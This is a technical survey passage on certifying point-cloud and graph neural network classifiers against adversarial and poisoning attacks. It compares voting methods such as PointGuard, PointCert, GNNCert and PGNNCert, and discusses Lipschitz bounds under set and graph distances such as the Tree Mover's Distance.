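### Random subsamples and fixed parts

An earlier method, *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021), chooses the parts at random. It classifies 10,000 random subsamples of 16 points each and takes the majority label. The clouds had 2,048 points, so if an attacker moves 30 of them, a random subsample avoids all 30 with probability 79%. The attack can affect only the other 21% of subsamples, so the label is safe if it leads the runner-up by more than 42 percentage points. As with Gaussian smoothing, the vote shares are estimates, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

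PointCert assigns points to parts by a fixed rule, so its guarantee is certain. It writes each point's coordinates as a string and applies a hash function, which turns any string into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. The remainder after dividing this number by the number of parts determines which part the point joins.

The table compares the two divisions for a cloud of 2,048 points when each vote uses about 16 points and the label wins by 80% to 20%. We calculated the figures from the two papers' formulas, ignoring sampling error and assuming that the label wins ties.

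| Attack | Points covered by PointGuard | Points covered by PointCert with 128 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Moving points | 44 | 19 |
| Adding points | 60 | 38 |
| Deleting points | 113 | 38 |

Deleting points does little harm to PointGuard because any 16 of the remaining points could already have been drawn from the clean cloud. In PointCert, deleting a point leaves a smaller part that the network has not classified before and may label differently. PointCert's guarantee, however, cannot fail through unlucky sampling, and PointCert needs 128 runs of the network instead of PointGuard's 10,000.

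On ModelNet40, PointGuard with PointNet had a certified accuracy of 69.7% against 30 moved points, while an attack of that size reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%. PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5% against 50, 100 and 150 deleted points, respectively. DUP-Net, which removes outlying points but has no certified guarantee, scored only about 3 to 4 percentage points higher under one deletion attack.

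Subsampling lowers accuracy on clean data, because 16 points describe an object only roughly. *EPiC* (2023), a paper on classifying partial point clouds, trained DGCNN on PointGuard's subsamples and measured 80.5% accuracy. In the experiments described earlier, the same type of network reached 90.4% with light Gaussian noise on 1,024 points.

PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% on ModelNet40 when an attacker could add, delete or move up to 50 points. Zhang and colleagues report 0% for both PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing in this test, but the difference in method alone does not explain PointGuard's result. With 16 of 2,048 points per subsample, PointGuard's formula certifies a prediction against 50 moved points whenever the label leads by more than 66 percentage points. PointCert needs a lead of 200 votes for the same guarantee, so it must have used at least 200 parts. The choice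 of part sizes therefore matters as much as the choice between random and fixed parts.

Gaussian smoothing could hardly have scored above zero in such tests. In PointGuard's version of the comparison, moving one point between opposite corners of the space is a perturbation of size 3.46. Certifying that distance at the comparison's noise level of 0.5 would take several trillion unanimous votes.

A network trained on whole objects classifies fragments poorly, so both papers train on fragments instead. For customers who cannot retrain the network, Zhang and colleagues add a second network that completes each fragment before the original network classifies it.

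Both methods divide the points without regard to their order, so a permutation-invariant network remains permutation-invariant after the vote, and the orbit theorem extends the certificates to every reordering. PointGuard also preserves rotation invariance because it selects points independently of their coordinates. In PointCert, however, even a one-degree rotation changes the coordinate strings and moves nearly every point to a different part, so the vote may change even if the network is rotation-invariant.

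### Slicing a point cloud by frequency

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) tries to extend voting to attacks that move every point slightly. Its method, FreqCert, links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes the patterns in which the resulting graph would vibrate, from slow waves across the whole object to fast ripples between neighbours. It finds the pattern in which each point moves most and divides the first 128 patterns into 32 frequency bands. For each band, it draws 128 points at random, favouring those whose main pattern lies near the middle of the band. The network classifies each of the 32 samples, and FreqCert outputs the majority label.

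The patterns depend only on distances between points, so reordering, rotating or reflecting the cloud generally doesn't change the distribution of slices. This is an advantage over PointCert's division.

Zhou and colleagues report nonzero certified accuracy on ModelNet40 for perturbations of up to 0.12 in L2 norm, compared with 0.02 for Gaussian smoothing. In their proof, they argue that a small perturbation leaves every point in the same slices, and conclude that the slices keep their labels. This does not follow, because the points still move within the slices, and a network may change its label when its input moves slightly. PointCert's argument works because the parts the attack doesn't touch are identical to the originals, but here the attack can touch every slice.

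The formula also contains an algebra mistake. The limit for a single point divides by the square root of the number of patterns, 128, while the limit for the whole vote multiplies by it. Correcting this makes the radius 64 times smaller but doesn't close the gap in the proof, so the reported figures are not valid certificates. The slices may still help in practice, since FreqCert kept more than 70% accuracy under a standard attack of size 1.0, but a stronger attack might lower accuracy further.

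### Dividing the edges of a graph

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the counting argument to classifiers of whole graphs. The attacker alters the graph to be classified at test time. GNNCert joins the numbers of an edge's two nodes into one string and hashes it to assign the edge to one of 30 parts. Every part keeps all nodes and their features but only its own edges. One added or deleted edge alters one part, so the certificate can cover at most 15 edge changes.

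To protect against changed features, GNNCert instead keeps all edges in every part and divides the nodes' features among the parts, with zeros in place of the missing ones. To protect against changes to both edges and features, it combines each of 30 groups of edges with each of 30 groups of features. This gives 900 votes, but one changed edge alters 30 of them, so GNNCert can still certify robustness to at most 15 changes.

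Xia and colleagues tested GNNCert on eight datasets, including molecules, proteins and social networks. On MUTAG, certified accuracy was 92% against one added or deleted edge. With fewer parts, three for every ten atoms, it was 90% against one edge and 54% against five. In another version, which divides the nodes, it was 59% against one added or deleted node with any number of edges.

GNNCert outperformed sparsity-aware smoothing in most of these tests and took 8 seconds on the MUTAG test graphs, compared with 38 for smoothing. However, Xia and colleagues set both of the smoothing method's flip probabilities to 0.3, which gives up the advantage of choosing them separately.

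Dividing a compound with 20 bonds into 30 parts leaves most parts with one bond or none, yet GNNCert's network classified such fragments from MUTAG with about 92% accuracy. It must therefore rely mainly on which atoms are present. A classifier that only counted atoms would be unaffected by any change to the bonds, but the tests did not include one.

### Renumbering the nodes can change the vote

GNNCert's division of the edges depends on how the nodes are numbered. For example, if the hash puts the strings "12" and "23" in one part and "13" in another, the path with edges 1–2 and 2–3 falls entirely in one part. If nodes 1 and 2 swap numbers, the edges become 1–2 and 1–3, which go to different parts. The network may then vote differently, even if it is isomorphism-invariant itself.

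GNNCert's guarantee therefore holds for edge changes under a fixed node numbering, not for graph edit distance. Even with a certificate for five edge changes, an isomorphic copy of the graph, which is at edit distance zero, may get a different label. The orbit theorem does not apply here because it requires the whole classifier, including the vote, to be invariant.

How much this matters depends on the application. Accounts in a social network may have permanent identifiers that an attacker cannot reassign. But anyone who submits a molecule can number its atoms freely and may try many numberings to find one that flips the vote.

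Xia and colleagues checked the effect of node order by putting the larger node number first in each edge's string instead of the smaller. Certified accuracy stayed at 92%. But they did not rename any nodes in this test, and individual predictions could have changed without changing the average.

Sorting the nodes into a standard order before hashing would restore invariance but could ruin the certificate, because one new edge might change the positions of many nodes and so alter many parts. Random division avoids this problem. One method in the comparison, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, draws a random tenth of the edges for each vote. The draw doesn't depend on the node numbering, so the ideal vote is isomorphism-invariant, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

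### Attacks on the training data

An attacker may also tamper with the training data (poisoning). A test-time certificate does not protect against this, because it holds only if the network stays the same.

Li and Wang's *AGNNCert* (2025) extends deterministic voting to test-time attacks that combine changes to edges, nodes and features. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same divisions against poisoning. Its method, PGNNCert, divides every training graph into parts and trains a separate network on each set of parts with the same index, so one altered edge changes the training data of only one network. At test time, PGNNCert divides the new graph by the same rule, and each network votes based on its own part.

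PGNNCert can divide a graph in two ways:

- **By edge.** Each edge goes to one part. Changing an edge alters one network, but changing a node can alter as many networks as the node has edges.
- **By node.** Each edge becomes two one-way links, and all links out of a node go to the same part. An inserted node can then send messages in only one part, so it alters one network however many edges it has. In node classification, changing a single edge can alter two networks.

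If 50 networks vote 40 to 10, the winning class stays the same when up to 15 of them are altered. Dividing the graph by edge then protects against 15 changed edges, or three inserted nodes with five edges each. Dividing it by node protects against 15 inserted nodes with any number of edges, but only seven changed edges.

The table shows certified accuracy on two sets of protein graphs when an attacker changes edges in the training data. Bagging, an older method with a probabilistic guarantee, trains its networks on random samples of the data.

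| Dataset | Method | No changes | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Proteins | PGNNCert, by edge | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Proteins | PGNNCert, by node | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD | PGNNCert, by edge | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD | PGNNCert, by node | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

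Li and colleagues also converted CIFAR-10 photographs into graphs of small image regions. With three changed edges, certified accuracy was about 48% when splitting by edge and 50% when splitting by node. With five changed edges, it fell to about 11% for both.

PGNNCert hashes node numbers, so renumbering a test graph can change its prediction, as with GNNCert. PGNNCert is also claimed to cover changed features, but in node classification every part contains all nodes with their features. Altering the features of a labelled training node can therefore change all the networks at once. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, conclude that the guarantee against changed features holds only for classifying whole graphs.

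### A classifier that ignores the edges

Gosch and colleagues also criticise PGNNCert's guarantee against changed edges in node classification. They compare it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that reads only the features of the node it classifies. An MLP ignores edges, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy however many edges the attacker changes. A more elaborate method is worthwhile only if its certified accuracy is higher than the MLP's.

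Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's division by node with 60 parts, using the published code and the original data splits, and its certified accuracy was below that of an MLP on every dataset they tried. In Cora-ML, for example, dividing the 7,981 edges into 60 parts leaves about 133 per part. These can touch at most 266 of the 2,810 nodes, so over 90% of the nodes have no neighbours in a given part. The networks therefore have little structure to learn from and perform much like an MLP or worse.

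The next table shows how much accuracy the edges can add when nobody attacks and there is no division:

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

On CiteSeer, even an undefended GCN does worse than the MLP. The same comparison would be useful for test-time certificates, since changing edges after training doesn't affect an MLP either.

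Gosch and colleagues propose a method called ST-GPA that fills in the missing structure. For each part, they train a first graph network, find pairs of nodes that it confidently places in the same class, and join them with artificial edges. This may add 20 times as many edges as the original graph contained. A second network then trains on the enriched part and casts the vote. The artificial edges in a part depend only on that part's data, so a poisoned edge still alters only one vote.

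With this addition, the method could use 800 parts, for a theoretical maximum of 400 changed edges. Its certified accuracy exceeded the MLP's over a range of attack sizes on both Cora-ML and PubMed. Clean accuracy was about 76% in one set of tests, so the gain over ignoring the edges is modest. The method also assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when this held for about 60% of the edges and worked well above 70%. On graphs with more than a million edges, computing the artificial edges took too much computation.

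Ignoring the edges does not help if the attacker falsifies the training labels, because an MLP learns from those too. Dividing the labels similarly leaves each network with too few. With 281 parts on Cora-ML, each network has four labels on average for seven classes. ST-GPA therefore spreads labels along the edges, then adds the network's most confident predictions as labels. With 80 parts, this raised clean accuracy from about 40% to about 80%.

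ST-GPA also avoids the numbering problem, because it assigns each edge by hashing the features of its two nodes. It hashes them in both orders and adds the results, so the order of the nodes doesn't matter. If the training procedure doesn't depend on the numbering either, the certificate extends to relabelled graphs and therefore to edit distance, counted in edges.

This division is valid only if the attacker cannot change the features, because the part an edge goes to must not depend on anything else the attacker controls. Changing the features of a node with ten edges could move all ten to new parts. Hashing features works best when nearly every node has different ones, as in citation networks. In a molecule whose atoms are described only by their chemical element, all carbon–carbon bonds would go to the same part, and most of the other parts would contain no bonds.

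## Guarantees from distances between sets and between graphs

A limit on how fast a network's scores change can also provide a certificate. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. The same constant holds for all inputs, so once it is known, certifying a prediction takes a single run of the network. If the input distance doesn't depend on the order of the points or the numbering of the nodes, the certificate also covers every reordered copy.

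### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Suppose a network scores a point cloud 1.5 for "chair" and 1.2 for "table", and L = 2. A perturbation of size r then moves the pair of scores by at most 2r. The shortest movement that closes the gap of 0.3 lowers one score by 0.15 and raises the other by 0.15, which has length 0.15 × √2, or about 0.212. Dividing by L shows that no perturbation smaller than 0.106 can change the label.

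In general, the radius is the margin between the top two scores divided by √2 × L, a special case of a formula that Brau and colleagues give for several norms. If L limits the change in the margin itself, the radius is the margin divided by L.

Finding a small valid L is the hard part. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but Brau and colleagues call it overly pessimistic. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the product exceeds a million, though the true constant is still 1.

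### Three distances between sets

For sets, L depends on how we measure the distance between them. Three distances are common:

- The **Wasserstein distance**, or earth mover's distance, gives each set a total weight of 1, divided equally among its points. It is the least work, in weight times distance, that turns one distribution of weight into the other.
- The **Hausdorff distance** is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other.
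- The **matching distance** pairs the points one to one so that the distances add up to as little as possible. If one set is larger, each unpaired point costs its distance from the origin.

The table shows what happens to the set {1, 2, 6} under three changes:

| Change | Wasserstein | Hausdorff | Matching | Change in mean | Change in maximum | Change in sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6 to 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
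| Move every point up by 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Add a second 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 6 |

For sets of numbers, the mean changes by at most the Wasserstein distance, the maximum by at most the Hausdorff distance, and the sum by at most the matching distance. The changes can equal these distances, but points that move in opposite directions can make them smaller.

### Which pooling suits which distance

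Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, proved this correspondence for vectors with d coordinates and calculated the constants. An asterisk marks those that hold only if all sets have the same number of points, M:

| Distance | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | M* | 1 | M* |
| Hausdorff | none | none | √d |
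| Matching | 1 | 1/M* | 1* |

Small examples show why some aggregation functions have no Lipschitz constant under certain distances. The sets {1, 1, 6} and {1, 6, 6} are at Hausdorff distance zero, but their means and sums differ, so neither the mean nor the sum has a Lipschitz constant under that distance. Duplicating every point of a set leaves the Wasserstein distance at zero but doubles the sum. Adding a point near the origin produces a set at a small matching distance from the original, but it can change the mean or the maximum a lot.

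Nikolentzos and Skianis also state that max pooling has no Lipschitz constant under the Wasserstein distance when set sizes vary, but their proof relies on sets of unlimited size. If no set has more than M points, each point carries at least 1/M of the weight. Lowering a coordinate's maximum by some amount then requires moving at least 1/M of the weight by that amount, so the Lipschitz constant for each coordinate is at most M. De Bie, Rakotoarison and colleagues had already noted in *Distribution-Based Invariant Deep Networks for Learning Meta-Features* (2020) that max pooling is discontinuous for general distributions, in which a distant point can carry arbitrarily little weight. They used averages instead and proved a Lipschitz bound for networks that take whole datasets as input. Their distance is a Wasserstein distance minimised over reorderings of the dataset's columns, which makes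 it an action-induced distance.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the points. Nikolentzos and Skianis proved that it can fail to be Lipschitz under all three distances, even for sets of equal size. Suppose the first coordinate of each point determines its weight, and the points are (0, 100) and (0, −100). They have equal weights, so the output is (0, 0). Moving the first point to (0.1, 100) raises its weight from 50% to 52.5%, which moves the output by about 5. The same movement would change the output more if the points were further apart. If the points stay within a bounded region and their number is fixed, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant under the Wasserstein and matching distances, but the constant grows with the size of the region. Under the Hausdorff distance it can still have none, because attention with equal weights is the mean, which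 has no finite constant under that distance.

### Whole networks and the number of points

For a network that processes each point, pools the results and processes the pooled vector, the bound is the product of the three steps' constants. With mean pooling, this is the product of the two ordinary networks' constants, whatever the number of points. With sum pooling, the bound can fail when set sizes vary, because of bias terms, the fixed values that a layer adds to its output. A new point at the origin adds nothing to the matching distance, but the first network may map it to a nonzero vector and so change the sum. Removing the biases from the first network prevents this.

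A single false point can also change the Hausdorff distance much more than the Wasserstein distance. Adding a point to a set of n points changes the Wasserstein distance by at most the point's average distance to the existing points, divided by n + 1, but changes the Hausdorff distance by the distance to the nearest existing point. If the network in the opening example uses mean pooling and its cloud has 1,024 points in a sphere of radius 1, the Wasserstein radius of 0.106 covers up to 57 points added anywhere in the sphere. A Hausdorff radius of 0.106 would not cover even one added point if it were more than 0.106 from the nearest existing point.

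Nikolentzos and Skianis tested this on trained networks. When they added the single point furthest from the origin in the whole ModelNet40 collection to each object, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points with mean pooling and 20.1 with max pooling. They also added random noise to every coordinate of every word in short film reviews, represented as sets of word vectors. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points with mean pooling and 4.8 with max pooling. The noise lay between 0 and 0.2, so it raised every coordinate by 0.1 on average. Noise centred on zero would largely cancel out in the mean, so this test probably overstates the weakness of mean pooling.

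They also checked the bounds on all 4,950 pairs of 100 test objects. For whole networks, the bounds were close to the largest observed changes with mean pooling, loose with sum pooling and very loose with max pooling. The networks had only one linear layer before the pooling and one after it, so deeper networks would probably give looser bounds.

### Embeddings with a bound in both directions

A constant function has L = 0 but is useless for classification. Researchers therefore also look for a lower bound on how far the output moves. A function E from sets to vectors is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants c and C such that

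c × d(X, Y) ≤ ‖E(X) − E(Y)‖ ≤ C × d(X, Y)

for all sets X and Y. Only the upper bound yields certificates, but the lower bound limits how much robustness the embedding can destroy. Suppose sets from different classes are always at least D apart. No classifier can have a radius above D/2 at both of two sets that are exactly D apart. If we instead compare embeddings and choose the class of the nearest known example, each known example has a radius of at least (c/C) × D/2. The embedding therefore costs at most a factor of C/c.

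Sorting gives such an embedding for sets of numbers. The L2 distance between two sorted lists of equal length equals the smallest L2 distance over all pairings of their entries. For sets of vectors, one can project all points onto several directions and sort the projections for each direction. But a sorted list has as many entries as the set has points, so this does not work directly for sets of different sizes.

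Amir and Dym (2025), in *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures*, remove this restriction in three steps:

1. They project the points onto a random direction.
2. They turn the sorted values into a step function on the interval from 0 to 1. For {1, 2, 6}, its height is 1 on the first third, 2 on the second and 6 on the last.
3. They multiply the step function by a cosine wave of random frequency and integrate, which gives one number.

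Repeating this with other directions and frequencies gives a vector of fixed length. An extra coordinate can record the number of points, since the step function is the same for {1, 2, 6} and {1, 1, 2, 2, 6, 6}. For sets of at most N points in d dimensions, 2Nd + 1 numbers are enough for a bi-Lipschitz embedding with almost any choice of directions and frequencies, or 6,145 numbers for 1,024 points in three dimensions. Amir and Dym also proved that no such embedding into vectors exists if the points may have arbitrary weights. When they replaced the max pooling in PointNet with their embedding, the network lost little accuracy even with 40 times fewer parameters, but this does not show how large its certified radius is.

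### Sums that barely separate different sets

Ordinary sum pooling does not have a useful lower bound on the distance between outputs in terms of the distance between input sets. Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, show this with the sets {−ε, ε} and {−2ε, 2ε}. Both add up to zero, so if each element passes through a smooth function before the sum, the first-order differences cancel and the remaining difference is proportional to ε². Making ε ten times smaller brings the sets ten times closer together but the outputs a hundred times closer.

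A Hölder exponent α describes this effect. The output difference is at least a constant times the input distance to the power α, so α = 1 is the Lipschitz case and larger values mean weaker separation of nearby inputs. Davidson and Dym averaged over random network weights and proved that, for sets of up to n elements, α is 3/2 for sums of ReLU units (if the biases cover the range of the data), at least n for sums of smooth functions, and 1 for sorting. With smooth functions and 16 elements, some pairs of sets have outputs that become about 10¹⁶ times closer when the sets become ten times closer.

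All of these functions also have a finite upper Lipschitz constant, so one could certify them. But a weak lower bound makes the margin tiny for some pairs of classes, and the layers after pooling have to amplify the difference. This raises L, which shrinks the radius again.

### Comparing graphs by their computation trees

The Tree Mover's Distance (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) is a distance between graphs that follows the steps of message passing. A node's computation tree has the node itself at the root, its neighbours on the next level, their neighbours on the level after that, and so on, and a node can appear more than once. A network with T message-passing layers computes each node's value from a tree with T + 1 levels.

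The distance between two trees is the distance between the features of their roots, plus a weight times the cost of the best matching between their branches. The cost of matching two branches is itself a tree distance, defined the same way down to the last level. If one root has more branches than the other, blank nodes with zero features fill the gaps. The distance between two graphs is the cost of the best matching between their trees.

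For example, suppose all nodes on the path 1–2–3 have feature 1, and someone deletes the edge 2–3. With two levels and weight 1, the three trees have 1, 2 and 1 branches before the deletion and 1, 1 and 0 after it. One best matching sends 2 to 1, 1 to 1, and 1 to 0, so the distance is 2.

Chuang and Jegelka proved a stability theorem for GIN, the message-passing network from the earlier experiments on MUTAG. Between two graphs, the network's output changes by at most their Tree Mover's Distance times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the network's learned functions. In this distance, the weights between levels come from Pascal's triangle. In the path example, a one-layer network that only adds up values outputs 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 before the deletion and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 after it, so the change equals the bound of 2.

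As with sum pooling for sets, bias terms can invalidate the bound, because a blank node adds nothing to the distance but may still send a nonzero message. Davidson and Dym avoid this by filling gaps with a vector that no real node can have. With this change, message-passing networks with ReLU, smooth or sorting-based pooling all have a finite upper constant.

### Newer networks with two-sided bounds

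Sums separate inputs weakly, and the separation gets weaker with each layer of message passing. Davidson and Dym proved that with three layers, α is at least 3 for ReLU sums and at least 16 for smooth sums. They trained several networks to distinguish pairs of trees that the networks should in theory be able to tell apart. GIN, GCN and GAT stayed at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while their sorting-based network, SortMPNN, reached 100%. On MUTAG, SortMPNN reached 91.0% and GIN 89.4%, a difference well within the variation between test splits.

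SortMPNN's lower bound held only on average over random weights, and the largest possible number of neighbours has to be known in advance. *FSW-GNN* (Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues, 2024) replaced sorting with the Fourier embedding and proved bounds in both directions for graphs of limited size with bounded features. The proof also gives SortMPNN a full two-sided bound. Sverdlov's later thesis reports 100% accuracy for FSW-GNN on two artificial tasks in which information has to travel up to 15 steps through a graph.

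The two-sided bound of Sverdlov and colleagues holds for the Tree Mover's Distance and also for the doubly stochastic distance. For two graphs of equal size without features, the latter is

min over S of ‖AS − SÃ‖

where A and Ã are the adjacency matrices. The entries of S are non-negative, and each row and column adds up to 1. If S were a permutation matrix, it would match every node with exactly one other. Here the matching is soft, so a node can be matched partly with one node and partly with another. Finding the best soft matching is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

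*Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) proves an upper bound for message passing on the distances between points in a point cloud, using a metric that rigid motions do not affect. A lower bound is possible only in the plane, because in higher dimensions these models give some different clouds the same output.

### Different graphs at distance zero

Message passing cannot distinguish all graphs. For example, every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles. If all nodes have the same features, each node receives the same messages in both graphs, however many layers the network has, so the final sums are equal.

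Message-passing networks cannot separate graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test cannot, as *WILTing Trees* (2025) notes. The test gives each node a colour based on its features, then repeatedly replaces that colour with a code for the node's colour and those of its neighbours. If two graphs end up with different counts of any colour, they are not isomorphic, but if all the counts match, the test is inconclusive.

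A distance that matches message-passing networks fails to separate the same graphs they do. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the Tree Mover's Distance separates the same graphs as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, so a six-node ring and two separate triangles are at distance zero. The doubly stochastic distance between them is also zero, since a soft matching can spread each node of one graph evenly over all six nodes of the other. Their graph edit distance is 4, because turning the ring into the triangles requires deleting two edges and inserting two others.

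A certificate for the ring therefore always covers the triangles too. The certificate is valid because the network gives both the same label, but if the task is to detect triangles, that label is wrong for one of them.

### What each distance permits

Graph edit distance counts every edge equally unless we assign different costs. The Tree Mover's Distance counts an edge more if many messages pass through it. The table compares the two distances for a two-layer network, with the weights from the stability theorem and feature 1 at every node. We calculated the upper bounds from Chuang and Jegelka's formulas.

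| Change | Graph edit distance | Tree Mover's Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an edge between nodes with 2 neighbours each | 1 | at most 12 |
| Delete an edge between nodes with 20 neighbours each | 1 | at most 84 |
| Turn a ring of six into two triangles | 4 | 0 |
| Change every feature by 0.01 in a ring of 100 nodes | 100, if each changed feature counts as one edit | at most 9 |

A Tree Mover's certificate suits small errors in many measurements, which edit distance treats as a huge change. It is less suitable against an attacker who can rewire a few edges of their choice, because changing edges at well-connected nodes quickly uses up the certified radius.

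The doubly stochastic distance is easier to compare with edit distance. A hard matching is one of the permitted soft matchings, and each edge edit changes two matrix entries, so if we measure ‖AS − SÃ‖ by adding up absolute values, the distance is at most twice the number of edited edges. A radius above 6 would cover every change of three edges. It would also cover graphs that differ by many edges but have a soft matching that makes ‖AS − SÃ‖ small. Certifying this radius therefore requires the label to stay the same on a larger set of graphs, which can be impossible even when no change of three edges alters the prediction.

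### From stability bounds to certified accuracy

None of these studies of pooling, embeddings and graph distances reports certified accuracy. Nikolentzos and Skianis measure distances and drops in accuracy, and Davidson and Dym and Sverdlov and colleagues report ordinary accuracy. Chuang and Jegelka plot a Lipschitz bound against the output changes of networks on MUTAG, but they estimate the constant as the largest ratio in a sample of graph pairs. Another pair may have a larger ratio, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold. By contrast, *Certified Robustness of Graph Classification against Topology Attack with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certified accuracy for up to 16 changed edges on synthetic graphs.

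With proven Lipschitz constants, the stability theorem would give valid certificates, but they would probably cover only small changes. In the two-layer setting of the table, deleting an edge between nodes with six neighbours each gives a Tree Mover's Distance of at most 28. The output of a network that only adds up values would change by 26, so the distance overestimates the change only slightly here. But if each of the network's three learned functions has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bound rises to 8 × 28 = 224, and the score would have to be more than 224 from the decision threshold to certify the deletion of a single edge.

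Better estimates of L alone would not solve the problem, because ordinary training does not encourage large margins relative to L. For images, Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers all have Lipschitz constant 1 by construction and whose training rewards large margins. A set network built from the same layers with mean pooling would have scores with L = 1 under the Wasserstein distance, so a single run would give both a prediction and its deterministic certificate. Graph networks are harder to treat this way, because adding up the neighbours' messages can amplify a change even if every learned function has constant 1.
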